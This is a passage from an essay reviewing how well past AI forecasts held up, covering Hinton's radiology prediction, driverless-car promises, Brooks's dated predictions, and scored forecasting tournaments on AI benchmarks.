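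The bare network was far stronger than the older search program and nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, but it would have won only about one game in fifty against the version that beat Lee. Even this slightly overstates what the network could do without search, because it had learned by imitating the results of search. Marcus was right that beating Lee took both the network and search.

The symbolic part deserves more of the credit in AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry. A language model suggests extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and a program that applies rules of logic tries to finish the proof. Of 30 problems, the logic program solved 14 alone, 18 with suggestions from rules that people had written, and 25 with the language model. In 2024, Marcus reasonably cited this system as support for the hybrid approach. The later language models that reached the gold-medal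 standard wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a separate logic program.

Marcus stretches the category of hybrid systems when he includes DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on the grounds that its developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers. They used those rules during training, to decide which answers to reward, and the finished model works through a problem without them. R1 is deep learning if the test is whether an ability comes from gradually adjusting a network's weights. If a rule-based marker were enough to make a system a hybrid, nearly every network that learned from answers a program could check would be one too.

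Supporters of deep learning can just as easily stretch the term until they can hardly lose a bet, by counting AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry and a chatbot with a calculator as deep learning without qualification. People who bet on a task can avoid this by agreeing beforehand whether the network may use search, run code or call a program that checks its work. They should bet separately on whether a network can do the task alone and whether any system containing one can do it.

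Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to separate deep learning from symbol manipulation. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, which rules they followed and what to do next. When a different harness let it run code, it wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. This fits Marcus's long-standing argument that intelligent systems need to manipulate symbols. But nobody built in at least the shorthand, which fits Hinton's argument that people shouldn't need to build in the symbols.

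## Which confident predictions of success failed?

Many optimistic forecasts have also failed to come true on time. The best-known failures mostly concern how soon machines would take over a whole job, such as reading medical scans or driving a taxi, whereas the sceptics who were proved wrong had mostly denied that a machine could do a particular task.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. He said people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. According to Inside Story, he then added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who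 was in the room, recalls that Bengio and Sutton were on stage too, that nobody objected, and that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which is the right way to judge the remark. Hinton predicted that networks would read scans better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps by 2026. In 2020 a Google team reported in Nature that its network had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in X-rays. But a 2021 review in the BMJ found that 34 of 36 such systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and that none matched the joint verdict of two or more. Breast screening was also a favourable case for networks, since it involves one kind of image and one main question. Marcus wrote in Nautilus in 2022 that programs sometimes misread dirt on an image, and that they made little or no use of the patient's written history.

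The prediction had therefore failed by 2021, at least for radiology in general. In a 2023 television interview, according to AuntMinnie, Hinton said he had been "off by a factor of two", which would move the date to about 2026. The revised prediction is harder to judge, because hospitals mostly use the networks to help radiologists and seldom test them against radiologists. Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that radiology has led medicine in adopting AI tools, and gives Hinton some credit for foresight.

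His advice has held up much worse. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expected the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over thirty years. One hospital can grow at the expense of others, but radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which suggests that employers in general still want more radiologists than they can find.

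An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped accepting radiology trainees, the last ones would have finished around 2021. With 3% of radiologists retiring each year, the profession would now be about 14% smaller.

Even a correct prediction might not have justified the advice. If hospitals train too many radiologists, some doctors have to learn another specialty, but if they train too few, patients wait years for more to be trained. When the date is as uncertain as "five years, or maybe ten", it makes sense to keep training people until machines have taken over the work.

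### Driverless cars, five years away

MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* remarks that self-driving cars have a habit of being five years away. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised them to everyone within five years in 2012, Musk made a similar prediction in 2014, and in 2015 Google promised a finished product in five years. Other promises from the same period were more specific:

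- In 2015, Musk predicted that the first fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021, as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) recalls.
- Wang Jin of the Chinese company Baidu said in 2015 that it would be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020, according to Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*
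- In 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that fully autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars* quotes him, and Fortune (2016) adds that he expected Lyft to have no human drivers left by 2025.
- Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021, and BMW a fully autonomous one by the same year, as Motor Authority reported.
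- Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York in 2017, a promise listed in Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*.
- In April 2019, Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat them all. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, reported that there were none to eat.

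All of these dates passed without the promised result. Uber, which had also hoped to replace its drivers, gave its self-driving unit and $400 million in cash to another company in December 2020. According to Pushing Pixels, Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021, as Zimmer's five years were running out.

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. In his latest full review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he found that eighteen had fallen due and none had come true, even late. This is a terrible record, but the eighteen failures aren't independent evidence. The executives were reading the same news and competing for the same investors, so they probably shared one mistake.

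Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, gave a better answer in 2016. He said that, according to newspapers, self-driving cars might be three years away or might be thirty, and that the truth was "a bit of both". Four years later Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix.

Waymo has grown quickly since. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Earlier in 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). According to state data, it gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, though it drives nearly half its miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,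 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Tesla has about 1,300, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk that again includes a million robotaxis among its targets.

The dated predictions about self-driving cars failed. Someone who bet in 2016 that most Lyft rides would still have a human driver in 2021 would have won easily. But it would have been a mistake to bet that driverless cars would never carry paying passengers through city traffic, because some now do. Deep learning is only partly responsible for that success, since Waymo's cars also rely on detailed maps and laser sensors. No car can yet drive everywhere and in all the weather that a person can.

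### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks once ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel, and promised to mark them every year until 2050. In most, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he marked seven more of them early, which left none open with a date before 2030.

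His caution has held up best for robots that have to handle the physical world. He had expected that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home, including steps, before 2026, and by mid-2026 he had still seen none do so. He also knew of no robot that could reliably help a frail person out of bed or carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door. He was sometimes too hopeful, as when he said that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

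He may have judged one prediction too soon. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He marked this as correct in mid-2026, arguing that Waymo would have ten cities by the end of the year and couldn't multiply that by five in 2027. Waymo had 14 by September, so it needs to grow about three and a half times to reach 50, which is still unlikely, but less so than he thought.

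Progress more clearly outpaced another of Brooks's predictions, that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. He conceded that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". But he did not accept that he had been wrong, because people still help the cars remotely. They don't steer, but they tell a car what to do next when it gets stuck. Brooks says it is believed that this happens every few miles, though the companies don't publish a figure.

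A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that this help matters. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. That day they passed more than 7,000 dead lights, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city.

Brooks has been consistent about this, since he was already asking about remote operators in his early scorecards. Still, a passenger can summon a car with nobody in it and ride across the city, as Brooks did about two dozen times in 2025. He seems to have been right about full autonomy but about eight years too pessimistic about the service.

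He did worse on deep learning itself. In January 2021 he called GPT-3 overhyped and doubted that anyone would look back fondly on the AI advances of 2020. Within two years, ChatGPT had made the same line of models famous. In 2018 he had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a success for that prediction, though he admits he had no idea they were coming. They are a poor example of something beyond deep learning, because they are deep networks.

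His record also looks better because of how he phrased his predictions. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if something happens before then, and it stays correct if the thing never happens. A claim that something will eventually happen has the opposite advantage, since it can't fail just because the thing is late. His dates were informative in 2018 because executives were publicly promising the opposite, and his score would mean much less if everyone had agreed with him.

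### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (by September at the latest), but he didn't specify whose code.

Anthropic itself is the most favourable place to test the prediction. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. If that share had been rising steadily, the prediction had still not quite come true at Anthropic eight months after the deadline. But anyone who had expected the share to stay below half would have been much further off.

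The prediction almost certainly failed by a wide margin for all the world's code, though nobody has a reliable count. For example, if companies like Anthropic write 5% of all new code and use AI for 80% of it, while everyone else uses AI for 30%, the overall share is about 33%. The forecast therefore looks nearly right or badly wrong depending on which programmers are included.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. If AI writes 90% of the lines, a programmer may still decide what to build, read the result and find out why it fails. The tools are clearly useful, though. Even Brooks, who expects much less of language models than their makers do, wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made real progress.

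### The optimism of the 1950s and 1960s

People who distrust today's forecasts often point to predictions made by the founders of AI. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to see what the founders had predicted.

Some early predictions about AI were as bold as their reputation. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date.

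Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work that requires adapting flexibly to rough surroundings and in some face-to-face services. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

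Muehlhauser also doubts that the optimism was general. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The earliest survey he found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while the largest group, 42%, correctly thought it would take more than 50. Enthusiasm was already cooling by then, so the same people might have answered differently in 1960, but the survey does show that experts of that period held a wide range of views.

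The 1980s boom is a poor example of the same mistake, because investors were mostly excited about expert systems for narrow commercial tasks, and senior researchers were already warning in 1984 that inflated hopes could end in an "AI winter".

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus challenged the early optimists, arguing that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser judges him largely right, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. Marcus later made a similar mistake with GPT-3.

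The pioneers weren't using deep learning, so their failures are weak evidence about what it can do but better evidence about how people forecast. A 1982 Fortune article described a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple system that works is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. An executive who had ridden in a self-driving prototype in 2016 could easily have made the same assumption.

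### Why the dates slipped

A demonstration rarely includes unusual cases. Suppose a car meets a particular strange situation once every 100,000 miles on average. The car has a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-mile trial without meeting it, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about 20 times a week. There are thousands of such situations, and engineers can't list them all beforehand.

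In November 2025, a delivery truck was unloading a long pallet on the steep street outside Brooks's house, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while he stood in its way. Brooks thought any human driver would have seen that the truck was staying put, and would have turned round. Waymo has also had trouble with floods. In May 2026, floodwater washed one of its cars off a road in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The company recalled its vehicles and didn't say the problems were fixed until October.

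When an error can kill somebody, rare failures also bring in regulators and lawyers. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, was ahead of Waymo until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems, and General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every city, as СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. A forecaster who looked only at the cars' average driving would have missed both setbacks. A hospital faces the same problem if it lets a network report on scans by itself, because somebody has to be responsible for a missed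 tumour.

Jobs also include tasks that researchers don't test. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, take tissue samples and decide which scan a patient needs. Suppose reading scans takes up 60% of their time and software halves that time. Each patient then needs 70% as much of a radiologist's time. If doctors respond to faster results by ordering scans for 43% more patients, the hospital needs about as many radiologists as before.

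Taxi drivers also do small jobs that people notice only when the driver is gone. Waymo pays people about $20 through an app for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

Even a product that works well takes time to spread. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, thinks people confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. Improvements may arrive every six months during a research boom, but he estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, that hardware takes longer, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. In 1987 he first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and 25 years later, in 2012, he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars.

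When a reader asked him whether these cycles were getting shorter, he dismissed the idea too quickly, replying that people always think their own time is different. He chose his own examples, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users within about three years because people already had the phones and computers they needed to use it. Amodei's forecast about code came much closer than Zimmer's about taxis, perhaps for a similar reason. A programmer can install a coding assistant in an afternoon, test its work before anyone depends on it, and discard its mistakes.

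## How accurate were forecasters who gave numbers?

Hinton, Musk and Zimmer gave dates but no probabilities, so a missed date doesn't show how bad their judgement was. Someone who gives each of ten events a 60% chance should expect about four of them not to happen. Since 2021, several organisations have collected AI forecasts with probabilities or numerical ranges, which others can score. Most forecasters in 2021 and 2022 badly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. Later results are more mixed, and some forecasters have overestimated progress.

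### Scoring a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happened and 0.7² = 0.49 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Exaggerating doesn't pay under this rule. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect to score

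0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21,

while one who says 100% can expect 0.30.

The logarithmic score compares forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave twice the probability that another did scores one bit higher, and one who gave four times the probability scores two bits higher. This score penalizes false certainty more heavily, because the penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens is infinite.

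One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration takes dozens of questions that don't all depend on the same thing.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, about whether AI would improve gradually or in leaps. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled within a few years, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds, then gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold under contest conditions by 2025. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and said more than 16%.

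In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so he earned at least one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because the two had given that outcome similar probabilities.

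A reader who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally, and who thought both had forecast carefully, could reasonably trust Yudkowsky twice as much afterwards. But Christiano said that neither of them had forecast carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Both thought gold unlikely. If Yudkowsky's forecast is taken as 16%, his Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

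Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little new ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, whose scale goes up to 50 for the hardest problems. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad in May, and in 2024 Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The sixth problem was rated 50, and no AI system even found the right answer. The contest happened to include no problems in the difficulty range that would have been informative.

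Epoch does consider the models reliable. Each wrote five proofs without a logical gap, even though it could submit only one answer per problem.

The argument is convincing about what people learned in July 2025, but it doesn't make the forecasts any more accurate. Christiano and Yudkowsky were forecasting in 2021 what AI would be able to do four years later. If it was already well known by May 2025 that AI could solve such problems, then AI reached the level they both thought unlikely a little before it won the medal.

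Christiano foresaw that gold would depend partly on which problems came up, since some are easy for machines and hard for people. So he also estimated the chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem under the same conditions, which he put at 4%. As he expected, no AI had done so by 2025, but several systems got full marks just a year later, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

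### The surprise of 2022

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters had to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, and give probabilities for higher and lower scores. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition math problems that Steinhardt's research group had created.

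When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and that it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They had put almost no probability on scores that high on either benchmark.

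The forecasters were more accurate on the other two benchmarks. Scores rose somewhat faster than they expected for recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat more slowly for recognising pictures subtly altered to fool the network.

The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on chance timing. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecasters were still wrong, because they had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. But a forecast for a single day is a poor measure of how well somebody understands a field that moves in jumps.

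Careless forecasting doesn't explain the miss either, although Hypermind's software did stop people from entering very wide ranges on some questions. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They didn't have that restriction, and still gave only about a one in four chance that the score would exceed 50.3%. Machine learning researchers probably expected less progress. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

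Forecasters who had seen the surprise did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was similar and, by his account, a little better.

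Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH this time but far off on MMLU again. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt checked it, although he had calculated that combining ideas from two existing models should already give about 74%. Outsiders were also at a disadvantage. One experienced forecaster skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before it became public.

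### The 2022 tournament

The largest study from that year is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 89 were experts. They forecast individually and then discussed their disagreements, and they could earn rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

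By mid-2025 there were answers to 38 of the 172 questions, four of them about AI benchmarks or the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
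| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated what happened, the superforecasters by much more. If these are treated as ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, the experts scored about 1.2, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.9 bits more than the superforecasters on the four questions. The total is 6 bits, or odds of 64 to 1 in favour of listening to the experts about AI. The evidence is much weaker than that total suggests, because all four outcomes depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so the superforecasters may have made one mistake rather than four.

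Across all the resolved questions, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but they removed 0.01 million.

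In both fields, the experts were more optimistic about their technology than the superforecasters were. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate, so an outsider in 2022 would not have done well on both subjects by always trusting the more optimistic specialists.

The organisers also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. This is a sobering result for human judgement, but it is weak evidence about AI forecasts in particular, because most of the 38 questions were on other subjects. Many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules, whereas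 assuming no change would have given very inaccurate forecasts for MATH.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would do in 2025. The 421 participants, who came mostly through the site's newsletter and social media, were a very different group from the superforecasters of 2022. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior AI professionals with strong views. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

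Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were good:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research problems (1.0 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
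| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were accurate partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model immediately raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the participants on the final leaderboard answered after the announcement, when predicting a FrontierMath score of 40% was less impressive than it would have been before.

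Still, these people erred in both directions, whereas earlier forecasters had consistently been too pessimistic. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of those who gave reasons for their SWE-bench forecasts argued that companies train hard for that test, and that scores usually rise quickly to near the maximum once they start climbing. Epoch found these arguments sensible and couldn't say why they had failed.

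Faults in the test may be part of the answer. Epoch thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were defective. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of the 500 in the set, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that wrote only correct programs might have scored about 84%. A model could still score higher, because the audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the expected solution can pass a faulty test.

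The participants did worse on events outside benchmarks. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and the survey included the chance that each rating would go up. The median answers were 60% for computer security, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26. Saying 50% each time would have earned 0.25. (OpenAI abolished the fourth rating, for persuasion, so that question had no answer.)

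Participants' largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast was that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given participants an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That doesn't explain the whole miss, because many participants assumed revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Participants also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

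Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores therefore gives little reason to believe a forecaster's date for human-level AI.

### A panel of experts on hard programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel, called LEAP, of AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score forecast for 2030, around the time the survey closed.

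This resembles 2022, but it is weaker evidence. The benchmark's problems change every few months, so a later model might score lower on a later set, although under the question's rules the answer can no longer be below 33%. The set was also small. According to a reader of the institute's post, it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the previous leaders one each.

With only 15 problems, chance matters a lot. A model that has a 20% chance of solving each one, independently, will get five or more right about one time in six. If four companies each enter such a model, at least one will reach 33% about half the time. Since the question concerned the best score by any model, the experts should have allowed for lucky results as well as real improvement. Their forecast of 14%, or about two problems, allowed for very little of either.

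### Forecasters who expected too much

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. It includes many dated numbers so that readers can check it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that measured progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

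The clearest overestimate was again for SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. The leading company's valuation was also several months behind the scenario. But OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen graded numbers concern compute, which grew roughly as expected. The graders averaged within each category first so that compute didn't dominate. Averaging all fifteen directly gives 75%. The graders also found an error in their original chart of METR's time horizon. Progress on that measure was 66% of the expected pace when compared with the faulty chart and 104% when compared with the corrected one. Overall, the scenario seems to have been too fast for 2025,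 but not by a factor of two.

Its authors were nonetheless good forecasters by the standards of the time. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff who entered the 2025 survey under their own names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Someone can forecast next year's numbers well and still write a scenario that runs too fast, because a scenario builds many such forecasts on one another and their errors can compound.

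Their longer-term forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group shortened its forecasts slightly again in August.

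In November 2026 the group went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the authors now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The update cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. If so, AI was speeding up research as much as the 2027 scenario had predicted for five months later.

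This doesn't change the grades for 2025, which rest on published scores and revenues. The newer claim rests on one estimate about one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, progress would probably be behind the scenario. But the forecasters were too optimistic about 2025 and seem to have been too pessimistic about 2026, and both times they revised their dates afterward.

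Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, have moved their median date for the first "weakly general" AI later since 2025. In July 2026 it was 23 August 2028. A median date can slip like this even if nobody becomes more sceptical. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, however long people have already waited, the median date is always about 23 months away, so it gets a month later with every month in which the event doesn't happen.

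The wording of the question may also matter. It requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, solve pronoun puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. Somebody also has to run all these tests on it. A forecaster could therefore think that AI was improving very quickly and still move the predicted date later, because companies have little reason to teach their flagship models an old video game.

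### Ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, tried forecasting tasks instead of benchmark scores. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. She scored her forecasts in August on Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models.

- Of the easier tasks, AI had clearly done two. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and solved the hardest Olympiad problem.
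- It could probably also make a simple choose-your-own-adventure game from a one-paragraph request, and was close to making a coherent four-minute film.
- Nobody could point to a child's birthday party that an AI had organised from start to finish, though it may well have been possible.
- Of the harder tasks, AI had perhaps managed one, research worthy of a top mathematics journal. It had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people doubted that it could write the paper well enough.
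- It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, had not matched a top player at a new card game, and had made neither a festival-quality film nor a first-rate text adventure.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her ten forecasts taken together are only weak evidence that she was too cautious. She gave five tasks an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of December and five a 20% chance, so the expected number of successes was five by then, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly. By mid-August AI had achieved between two and four, depending on how generously one counts the game and the mathematics. Progress in mathematics was certainly faster than she expected.

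### What researchers expected in the longer run

Since 2016, the AI Impacts project has surveyed machine learning researchers about when AI will reach specific milestones. In the first survey, which 352 researchers answered, the median forecast for AI translating as well as an amateur was 2024, which was about right. The median forecast for writing good high-school essays was 2026, but language models could do this by 2023.

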